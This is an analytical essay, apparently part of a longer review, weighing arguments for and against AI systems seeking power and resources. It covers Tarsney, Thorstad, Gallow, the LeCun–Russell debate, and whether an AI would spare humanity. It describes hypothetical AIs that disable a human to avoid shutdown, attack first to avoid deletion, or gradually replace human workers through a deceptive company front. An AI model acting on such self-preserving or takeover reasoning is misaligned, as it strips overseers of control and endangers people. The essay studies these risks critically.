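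Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree. The branch is the agent's choice at some points and random at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. Tarsney treats power as access to a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of arguments like Omohundro's that any sufficiently advanced agent would come to do so.

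Tarsney represents complete ignorance about the agent's goals by making them random, subject to three conditions. The method that generates them treats every outcome alike, allows every way of valuing the outcomes, and practically never produces an agent that values them all equally. A kind of power is weakly convergent if an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the option with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1.

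He tests four definitions of power:

| Name | Option X gives more power than option Y if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | Strictly convergent |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y does, with room to shift each one in any direction | Absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion | X would meet the inclusion test if you relabelled Y's outcomes | Only weakly convergent |
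| Permuted interiority | X would meet the interiority test if you relabelled Y's outcomes | Strictly convergent |

Suppose X guarantees the agent its choice of tea or coffee, while Y guarantees tea. An agent that prefers coffee will choose X, and one that prefers tea will pick at random because it can get tea either way. If half of all agents prefer each drink, three quarters will choose X. Interiority gives a stronger result because every agent with a preference gains something. Money is a rough example, if having more of it lets an agent raise the probability of any outcome it likes.

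Tarsney uses inclusion to support the claim that survival is a convergent instrumental goal. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options. Similarly, free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. If an agent strictly prefers a more powerful position, it will accept some small loss or risk to reach that position.

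But real options rarely meet the inclusion test, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, a choice between two jobs in Paris doesn't include a job in Rome. Relabelling the outcomes makes such options comparable, but power then predicts agents' choices less well. Suppose going up gives a 1/2 chance of tea, a 1/3 chance of coffee and a 1/6 chance of water. Going down gives the agent a choice of two lotteries. The first swaps the chances of tea and coffee, and the second gives a 1/6 chance of tea, a 2/3 chance of coffee and a 1/6 chance of water. Going down gives more power by permuted inclusion, but agents that prefer tea to coffee will go up and agents that prefer coffee to tea will go down. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway, so agents with random goals are equally likely to go either way.

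Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to do. Imagine a draw with ten tickets, one for each of ten possible outcomes. The agent can either remove one ticket or add two extra tickets for one outcome. An easy-to-please agent gives nine outcomes a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. A hard-to-please agent gives only the best outcome a value of 1 and the rest 0. The options have these expected values:

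| Agent | Remove a ticket | Add two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent will remove the worst outcome, and the hard-to-please agent will add tickets for the best. So you can't say which option agents are more likely to choose without knowing something about their goals. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for predicting behaviour.

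The prediction is stronger for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as good, so most such agents will want it unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has large drawbacks.

For example, suppose an agent values absolute power at 1, a failed attempt to get it at 0, and its present prospects at 0.3. It will try if its chance of success is above 30%. If its present prospects are worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. An AI that shares the world with strong rivals might never have such a good chance, and an AI that already expects to get most of what it wants would have little to gain. Tarsney's results therefore apply most strongly to a superintelligence that people could not stop, and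 much less to AI systems that other agents can hold in check.

Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and he thinks developers might make them reliably safe. His agents judge only outcomes, so they can't object to seizing power as such. He expects that allowing such objections would rule out absolute convergence, but not necessarily the weaker kinds. He argues that if we knew nothing about an agent's attitude to power, it would be natural to suppose that it was equally likely to be drawn to power or averse to it. But developers will know something about the systems they train, and can try to instil an aversion to power.

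An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. If they wanted different pizzas and refused to give way, one person could have the power to choose only if the others lacked the power to object. Similarly, an AI that sought power over the world would have to disempower people to some extent if it wanted a different future from theirs and neither side would yield.

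## The case that resource-seeking should not be expected

Most people who doubt the resource argument accept that resources would help an AI achieve many different goals, but they deny that the AI would therefore try to get them, or would try hard enough to endanger humanity. Some find a gap in the reasoning. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think developers can easily avoid building machines that behave this way.

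### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they talk about instrumental convergence:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

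Bostrom argues that resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that this implies many intelligent agents would likely seek them. Thorstad argues that this doesn't follow, because agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He also argues that the case for danger needs a much stronger claim, that agents would seek resources to the point of taking permanent control over humanity. Most people pursue money, but far fewer pursue it at serious cost to others, and almost nobody tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks most people wouldn't even want such control.

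These distinctions are sound, but the third claim is in one respect stronger than the danger argument requires. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that some deployed systems will seek power, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough. Carlsmith would still have to explain why even one such system would lack the scruples that stop most people.

### How badly misaligned an AI would have to be

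The usual explanation for why an AI would disempower humans is misalignment, but Thorstad argues that ordinary misalignment wouldn't be enough. He describes two kinds that would. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it minds disempowerment but values something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the loss. For example, an AI that counted disempowerment as -1,000 and each new theorem as +1 would accept disempowerment in exchange for 1,001 theorems.

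Defenders of the argument give examples of training or instructions going wrong. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. In a real experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

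Thorstad answers that the real examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that Russell's story assumes an AI too primitive to understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests.

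The answers show that the model interpreted the instructions far better than Russell's imaginary machine. But they are weak evidence of what a model would do, because it gives up nothing by refusing a hypothetical plan. Thorstad himself points out that a system that aimed to disempower people would have good reason to hide that aim.

He also notes that no known case of a goal generalising badly is nearly as severe as the danger argument requires. But no AI has yet been in a position to disempower humanity, so defenders of the argument wouldn't expect to have seen such a case.

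### Dreamland

Thorstad has three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. The first is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. If AI systems avoid shutdown, that helps explain why people couldn't stop one that was already seeking power over them. It doesn't show that an AI would seek such power, since it might want to stay on to help people or save the whales. This objection is mostly right, although an AI that people can't switch off has already taken some control from them, whatever it wants.

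His second objection is a thought experiment that changes the earlier example of two doors. In that example, shutdown is behind the left door and three other final states are behind the right, and three quarters of patient agents with random rewards go right. The thought experiment replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of nine connected states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep in slightly different ways. Nine of the twelve states are now in Dreamland, so three quarters of these agents will go there.

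If the result is realistic, developers can protect people by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If it isn't, presumably because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer. A defender could reply that the states of the real world differ in ways an agent is likely to care about, while those of Dreamland don't. That is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about what agents care about, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

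The third objection is that the vote counts all reward functions equally, even very unlikely ones. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at -100, blackmailing her at -150 and murdering her at -500. If you assign those four values to the four acts in every possible way, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the arrangements. Nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made most of those arrangements very unlikely. He thinks a superintelligence could likewise come to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, even if its training and moral learning were imperfect.

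This is a strong objection to treating the vote as a probability, but it gives less reason to expect that an AI will turn out like Thorstad, since he had human instincts and a human childhood. Krakovna and Kramar also show that the same training can fit reward functions that differ on shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad suitably limits his conclusion to the claim that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he does not claim that AI is safe.

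### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) grants the argument's defenders more than Thorstad does. He supposes that a superintelligence called Sia has final goals, which he calls intrinsic desires, and that these are effectively random because nobody has influenced them. He then asks what she would be likely to choose.

Sia's desires are random in three senses. On average, no possible world satisfies her better than any other. A world is as likely to be better than average for her by a given amount as it is to be worse by that amount. You can't infer anything about how much she likes one world from how much she likes another.

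So in any one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. Every set of desires that favours taking over a power station has an equally likely mirror image that favours leaving it alone. This holds however useful the power station would be for making paperclips.

Gallow does find three biases in Sia's choices. One is that when she has at least three options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one with a predictable result. An option that is certain to produce one world might be wonderful or terrible for her, but if an option could lead to any of a hundred worlds, their values tend to average out, so it is seldom the best or the worst. Gallow measures predictability by squaring the probability of each possible world, adding the squares and taking the square root. A certain result scores 1, a coin toss about 0.71, and four equally likely results 0.5. In his illustration,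 which assumes that her desires follow a bell curve, Sia's chances of picking these three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%, respectively.

Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can choose between two prizes, and if she changes them, she will certainly take the first. Keeping them is best for her if either of the two worlds where she keeps them is better than the one where she changes them. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, that happens two times in three.

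The last bias is towards having more choices later. Imagine that Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and she is equally likely to want any of them most, she has an 80% chance of waiting.

Gallow doesn't think any of this makes catastrophe the likely result. The outcome of trying to get rid of humanity might be unpredictable, because it would depend on how people fought back. Getting rid of humanity might also leave Sia with fewer choices, because dealing with other agents creates decisions to make. And a bias towards having more choices can lead her to risk her own survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same two options again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she is more likely to play. The game is artificial, since staying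 alive usually leaves more choices open than risking death.

Even a real bias toward an action may not make that action likely. Gallow says that if someone asked him for a number between one and a billion, he would be more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say either.

The easiest condition to doubt is that Sia's feelings about one world are no evidence of her feelings about another. An AI that wanted paperclips would like a world with a million and one of them about as much as a world with a million. General-purpose resources are useful largely because goals have this kind of pattern, which Gallow's method almost never produces. Sia can also care about her own actions, not only their results, which is partly why Gallow finds less convergence than Tarsney does.

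Replying to readers of a draft, Gallow agreed that the place to object was his way of making desires random, but asked critics which method they would use instead. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that "most" goals favour resources, because they also need a way of counting goals. He also considered early actions that open up many later plans, as developing better technology might. Sia's liking for choices would favour such actions, her liking for predictability would count against them, and he had "no idea" which would outweigh the other.

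In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This goes further than Gallow, who finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

### More resources than what?

Gallow looks at what an agent would choose, while Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to say that acquiring resources "promotes" a goal. The natural answer is that it makes success more likely, and Sharadin argues that this must mean more likely than under some particular alternative.

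His example is a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. The claim that Brett has a reason to eat people whatever his goals sounds alarming, but it should worry you only if you expect people and poison to be his only options.

Sharadin thinks the resource argument relies on the same trick. Almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with none, but that is dangerous only if there is no option in between. The argument would be worrying if almost any agent did better by seeking extreme resources than moderate ones, but Sharadin says this is false. A million dollars is no better for him than one dollar if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, and it is worse if he wants to be middle class.

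Some goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, have no natural end. Sharadin accepts that having vast resources would help with such goals, but having them is different from pursuing them. He would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail badly. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire.

A defender of the argument will reply that acquiring resources would be much easier for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the drawbacks are small without knowing the agent's goals. That is true of some drawbacks, such as having to interrupt its calculations. But the time a project takes and the risk that it will fail matter to agents with very different goals, and greater ability reduces both.

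The gum example is also weaker than it looks. The shop might close early or someone might buy the last packet, and an agent with enough resources could guard against either. Its reason to do so would be tiny, and Sharadin suspects that such reasons are usually extremely weak. A person would ignore one because other things matter more, but an AI that cared only about gum would have no reason to ignore it unless acting on it hindered its own plan.

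### Could an AI think better of its goal?

People sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask why a superintelligence couldn't. They criticise the argument that AI poses an existential risk because a superintelligence would escape human control and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

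Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to people who fear it, the program can reason its way to bank robbery and murder, like Omohundro's chess robot, but apparently can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit arbitrary. They ask why a program that can think of robbing a bank can't also question its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent AI could question its goal but would rarely change it. The AI's only standard for judging whether another goal is better is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice led to more paperclips, and would usually keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI offered it a huge number of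 paperclips to do so. Häggström adds that greater intelligence also stops an agent from believing falsehoods. If "better" means "more wins at Go" to a Go-playing program, it is false that sparing people is better when the number of wins stays the same.

This reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but thinks nobody can rule it out, so the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three were true, humanity might not be safe. If pleasure were the only thing of moral value, the right thing to do might be to replace people with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

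Häggström's answer is convincing for an AI that already has one settled final goal, though he admits that assuming such a goal is slightly circular. People have many conflicting goals, so they can use some to criticise others, and an AI trained on human writing might be able to do the same. Whether that made it kinder would depend on which goals it ended up favouring.

### Dominance and evolution

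In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans evolved as social primates, and intelligence helped individuals gain status and have children. But intelligence no more creates a drive for domination "than horns do". Orangutans are clever and mostly live alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. AI didn't evolve by natural selection, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody gives it one.

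Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" misleads people, because an animal's goals are drives it has in every situation, while a program's are narrow targets that depend on the context.

This is a good objection to arguments that extrapolate from animals. In January 2026, Harari told an audience at Davos that evolution had shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggested that this view of evolution was skewed. Harari's claim would also be poor evidence about machines that evolution didn't produce.

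The objection weakens the resource argument much less, because Omohundro's chess robot has no survival instinct. Russell made this point in an online exchange with LeCun, Zador and others, reproduced in a forum post titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a Markov decision process in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance of interference, the optimal policy is to press the button, even if the robot has no hatred or love of power.

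Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate, and that the robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that his model didn't include retaliation, and that a robot nobody could switch off was an outcome he wanted to avoid. Russell's model proves that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without a built-in drive to do so. But Zador is right that it doesn't show how often attacking people would be the best plan in the real world.

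LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are weaker motives than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. But an orangutan that lives alone in a forest has little to gain from ruling others, so its restraint is weak evidence of how an AI with much to gain would behave.

### Goals with limits

Developers could also design AIs to avoid the problem. LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. More generally, a goal can cover one small task, expire at a deadline or limit the AI's effort. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* likewise argues that well-designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside.

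Limited goals remove many reasons to acquire resources, but an AI may still have reason to make success more certain. Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Russell argued that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". Suppose success is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off first. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99, and pressing the button is worth 1. Yann LeCun's answer was to add safeguards to the objective. If the objective subtracts 0.05 for pressing the button, pressing it is worth only 0.95, and the robot leaves the human alone.

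But a penalty deters the robot only if it outweighs what the robot gains by pressing the button. If the chance of interference rises to 10%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.90, less than pressing the button is worth, so the robot presses it again. A penalty for harming people also wouldn't stop the robot from building Zador's force field. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such exceptions to write them all into an objective.

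An AI could instead settle for a plan that is good enough. If it accepted any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it would have no reason to pursue the last few per cent. But a plan that involved seizing the building might also meet that threshold, so developers would still need a separate limit on side effects.

An agent guided by rules or character can reject an action without weighing its benefits against its risks. An honest accountant doesn't calculate whether this year's fraud would be worth it, because she doesn't treat fraud as an option. An AI with a similar character could want more computing power and still not steal it, a possibility that Thorstad accuses the argument's defenders of neglecting. LeCun expected AI systems to need partly trainable objectives, so that people could teach them to behave, as they teach children. Bengio, who also had hopes for learned values,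 warned that systems trained to judge other systems tend to be biased.

A more serious difficulty is that training may not produce the limit or the character that developers intended. Suppose every training task ends within an hour. A model that stops after an hour may have learned to stop when the time is up, to stop when the user is satisfied, or to keep going until somebody resets it. Developers couldn't tell from the training tasks alone which of these it had learned, but the three could lead to very different behaviour on a year-long project. Developers can test longer tasks, but they can't safely test what an AI would do if it really could take over.

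### What each side would have to show

Turner complains in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants never identified the question that divided them. He thinks they should have discussed how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, given what they believed about the AI's objective and environment, or how likely training is to produce power-seeking.

To make their case on those terms, defenders need evidence about training as well as about possible goals. They would have to show that the methods developers actually use are likely to produce at least one very capable system that keeps pursuing its aims beyond its assigned task, cares too little about people to hold back, and can take what it wants with little effort or risk. Showing that a model will break a minor rule to finish a task would support part of this claim. A model that broke more serious rules as the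 stakes rose would be much more worrying.

How much sceptics must show depends on what they claim. Thorstad, Gallow and Sharadin say that particular arguments don't establish the danger, so they need only find a gap in each one. LeCun says that the dangerous behaviour is "easily avoidable", so he needs positive evidence that an AI's limits and good character will hold in situations unlike its training.

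The case against expecting resource-seeking also requires developers to use the safeguards. LeCun and Russell both cited Facebook, which had stopped trying to maximise clicks. Russell thought this showed that competent people give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed that they notice and correct the mistake. Both are right about Facebook, but its software couldn't resist the correction.

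Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not. If developers built 100 powerful systems and each independently had a 99.9% chance of being safe, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one wasn't. LeCun expected that a specialised defensive AI with similar computing power would defeat any rogue system, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". That is usually true in chess, where the specialist knows the rules in advance, but a defensive AI in the real world would have to anticipate attacks that nobody had thought of.

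## Whether an AI that sought resources would leave humans alive

An AI that sought resources could acquire nearly all of them and still leave people alive. Butler's machines would look after people because the machines needed them. More recent writers add that space holds far more resources than Earth, that people might have something to sell, that fighting would use up resources, and that even slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them.

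### The price of sparing the Earth

The Earth catches very little of the Sun's light. At the Earth's distance d, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, so its share is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

The Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 × 10^6 metres and is about d = 1.5 × 10^11 metres from the Sun, so it intercepts r²/4d² of the Sun's light, which is about 4.5 × 10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only about that share of the energy. Some optimists conclude that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone.

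In 2024 Yudkowsky replied that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could spend that on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, but he won't send you $77 just because he can spare it. Yudkowsky argued that an agent with no interest in a goal won't give up even a tiny part of its income for it.

Commenters objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. He can't afford to give $77 to everyone on Earth, but an AI would have to spare only one Earth. Another commenter answered that humanity wouldn't be the only candidate for charity, since the AI might have just as much reason to preserve its own obsolete predecessors. The objectors may be right about Arnault, but Yudkowsky's narrower point still holds, that you can't infer what someone will spend money on from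 how much they have.

He also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies do want AI that works hard, but an AI can work hard for customers without wanting every joule for itself, so commercial pressure supports only part of his case.

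The sunlight figure also applies only to the end of an AI's expansion, when the collectors are already in place. At the beginning, its factories would all be on Earth, and leaving the planet alone could mean giving up a large part of the resources available to it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post added that more energy early on would let an AI launch probes sooner and reach star systems that the expansion of the universe will later carry out of range.

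However, people need only a small fraction of the planet's sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of what the Earth intercepts. Growing food takes much more than that, but an AI that wanted to keep people alive could clearly spare the energy.

### What people could sell

An AI that cared nothing for people might still pay them for something. The usual argument for this relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each write reports or clean rooms:

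| | Reports written in an hour | Rooms cleaned in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

In the time it takes each of them to clean a room, the AI could write ten reports and the person could write one. If the person cleans a room for the AI in exchange for five reports, the AI gives up five reports instead of ten, and the person gets five for an hour's work instead of one.

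Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic and works through a similar example with hot dogs and buns, but he objects that the principle assumes the worker will continue to exist. In an eight-hour day, the person cleans eight rooms, which frees the AI to write at most 80 more reports. But the person needs land and sunlight to live. If computers on the same land could write 1,000 reports a day, the AI could outbid the person for it, because the person's wages can never exceed the value of 80 reports. Horses were in this position when cars arrived. They could still pull carts, but for many of them the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, and Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not prevent horses from being sent to glue factories.

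People who owned the land could live on the rent if the AI respected their ownership. Suppose the AI pays 600 reports a day for land that lets it write 1,000, a gain of 400. If it could seize and hold the land for the equivalent of 100 reports a day, it would gain 900. The AI gains more by seizing the land whenever that costs less than the rent, unless it would also lose other trade that it values.

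People who think trade is hopeless often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) of AI Impacts argues that they are wrong about why. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying glue to a crack in a wall. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar, and guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, more than the crumbs she thinks fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in the United States cost about $35 an hour.

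People could profitably hire ants, and Grace thinks they don't because people and ants can't communicate. Even "leave the house and we'll put a plate of honey in the garden" would benefit both sides, but people can't make the ants that offer. An AI could easily make people an offer, so the most important obstacle to trade between people and ants wouldn't exist between an AI and people.

Grace admits that ants can do many things humans can't, while people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. Being able to communicate also doesn't guarantee trade. People communicate with horses and dogs well enough to get a lot of work out of them, but they own the animals and decide what to give them. Grace's argument is a good reason to stop using ants as proof that a superintelligence would have no use for people, but it doesn't show that people would be paid enough to live on.

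### The cost of fighting

Barnett, who had criticised AI analogies in general, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that most people and countries get what they want through trade, even from those much weaker than themselves. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, but it has little to gain from it. Likewise, an AI that attacked people would have to overcome their resistance, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Barnett concluded that even a small disadvantage could deter it, because it could get almost the same raw materials elsewhere.

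Others answered that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone knew they were under attack. It would then lose almost nothing by attacking. This reply depends on a technology that nobody has built, and on no other AI being strong enough to oppose it. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that has rivals or isn't sure of winning.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to analyse AI systems of roughly human ability that would have some chance against humanity but could not be sure of winning. Under present law, such an AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to delete it and the state would back the company, so the AI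 has reason to act first.

In their model, each side can either attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Either way, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of sensible choices by each side producing a bad result for both. Salib and Goldstein made up the numbers, but the result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

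The threat of punishment wouldn't deter the AI, because it already expects deletion. A legal right not to be switched off could help, but only if there is enough to divide between humans and the AI. The AI would have to get more than 1,000, or it would do better to rebel. Humans would have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, which would let it attack them and get 5,000. A total of 5,000 is enough to meet both conditions, but 3,999 is not. The AI would also have to believe that humans wouldn't take the right away later.

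Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the deal. No court could enforce an agreement not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left if the AI broke it. In their model, each side earns 3 points from every trade, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack.

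In this total, the last trade is worth as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein expect that discounting later trades would generally just raise the number needed, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts γ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never exceeds 3,000. Frequent trades make the condition easier to meet, because less time passes between them.

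Contract rights also don't remove the danger that both sides attack because each expects the other to. An AI that offers to trade with humans who attack it still gets nothing, while it would get 1,000 by fighting back. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, the AI does better to trade only when it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to trade too.

Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities as evidence that trade brings peace. Cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Both cases are encouraging, but they involve groups of humans, who can't copy themselves to do the other group's work as an AI could.

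That difference matters because the scheme requires human labour to stay valuable. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep it valuable long after AI surpasses people at every task, though they accept that it might not. If human labour lost its value, an AI would have reason to keep the peace only until it had bought the resources it wanted. They also say that an AI able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear them. Even if the scheme worked, an AI could use its contracts to acquire ever more computing power lawfully, so people might avoid a war and still be disempowered.

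### Slight concern for people

Yudkowsky's point about the $77 applies to an AI that doesn't care about people at all. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care about them a little, and that this could be enough for it to spare them, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. Humans are the most intelligent agents anyone has met, and they show at least some kindness to weaker creatures. By the sunlight figure, an AI would let sunlight through to the Earth if it valued human survival at more than 4.5 × 10^-10 of what it could do with the entire Sun.

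An AI that cares slightly about people might care just as much about countless other things, but one commenter pointed out that people have the advantage of already existing. An AI that takes over the Earth has to decide what happens to them, while it doesn't have to think about most of the species it could create.

One objection is that an AI that cares a little about humans may not care enough to keep them alive. Suppose an AI would pay a dollar to keep you alive. That is enough while air and food are readily available, but if the AI is taking the planet apart, you will need a sealed habitat and a place on a spacecraft, which cost more than it will pay. Similarly, gorillas are endangered even though many people wish them well.

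The AI might also care about the wrong thing. It might like some pattern in human brains and fill its computers with copies of that pattern, but have no use for the rest of the person. Or it might keep people as pets. They would be alive and perhaps comfortable, but the AI would decide where they lived and whether they had children, as people do for dogs.

Soares argued with Christiano about this at length. One reader complained that Christiano was only saying "I don't know", which gave Soares nothing to refute. Another replied that "I don't know" is the right answer when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Christiano can cast doubt on near-certain extinction without showing that an AI would be kind. He would need to show it before people could rely on that kindness, though, and nobody knows how to make sure that an AI would care about humans in the right way.

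An AI could also have a selfish reason to act as if it cared. Some of Yudkowsky's commenters suggest that it might meet alien superintelligences that distrust anything that killed its creators, or that it might suspect it is in a simulation that tests how it treats humans. If it put the chance of such a test at even one in a million, that would be over 2,000 times the fraction of sunlight it would give up by sparing people. But the AI would also have to think that the testers wanted it to spare people. If it thought they were just as likely to reward it for killing people, the two possibilities would cancel out.

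### While machines still need people

A new superintelligence would depend on people to make its chips, repair its buildings and operate the power stations that supply its electricity. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, criticises Benson-Tilsen and Soares for leaving this dependence out of the model behind their valley theorem. A real AI could accidentally destroy itself by wrecking the economy that makes its spare parts. Neyer thinks it might therefore be very gentle with people.

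Neyer worked on data-centre reliability at Google, where he found that getting a robot to plug optical cables back in reliably was "really, really hard". A person can do that job and thousands of others on about 90 watts. People also heal, and they reproduce without factories. Neyer asks why an AI would risk its own destruction to replace a workforce that already exists.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that this is a good argument against killing everyone suddenly but not against gradually automating their work. He added that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people instead of treating them well. Donald Hobson, another commenter, described how an AI might stop depending on people. It could earn money online, pose as the remote head of a small robotics company, and build robots that can make more robots. The robots could be ten times slower than human workers,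 as long as they were reliable, because the AI could wait.

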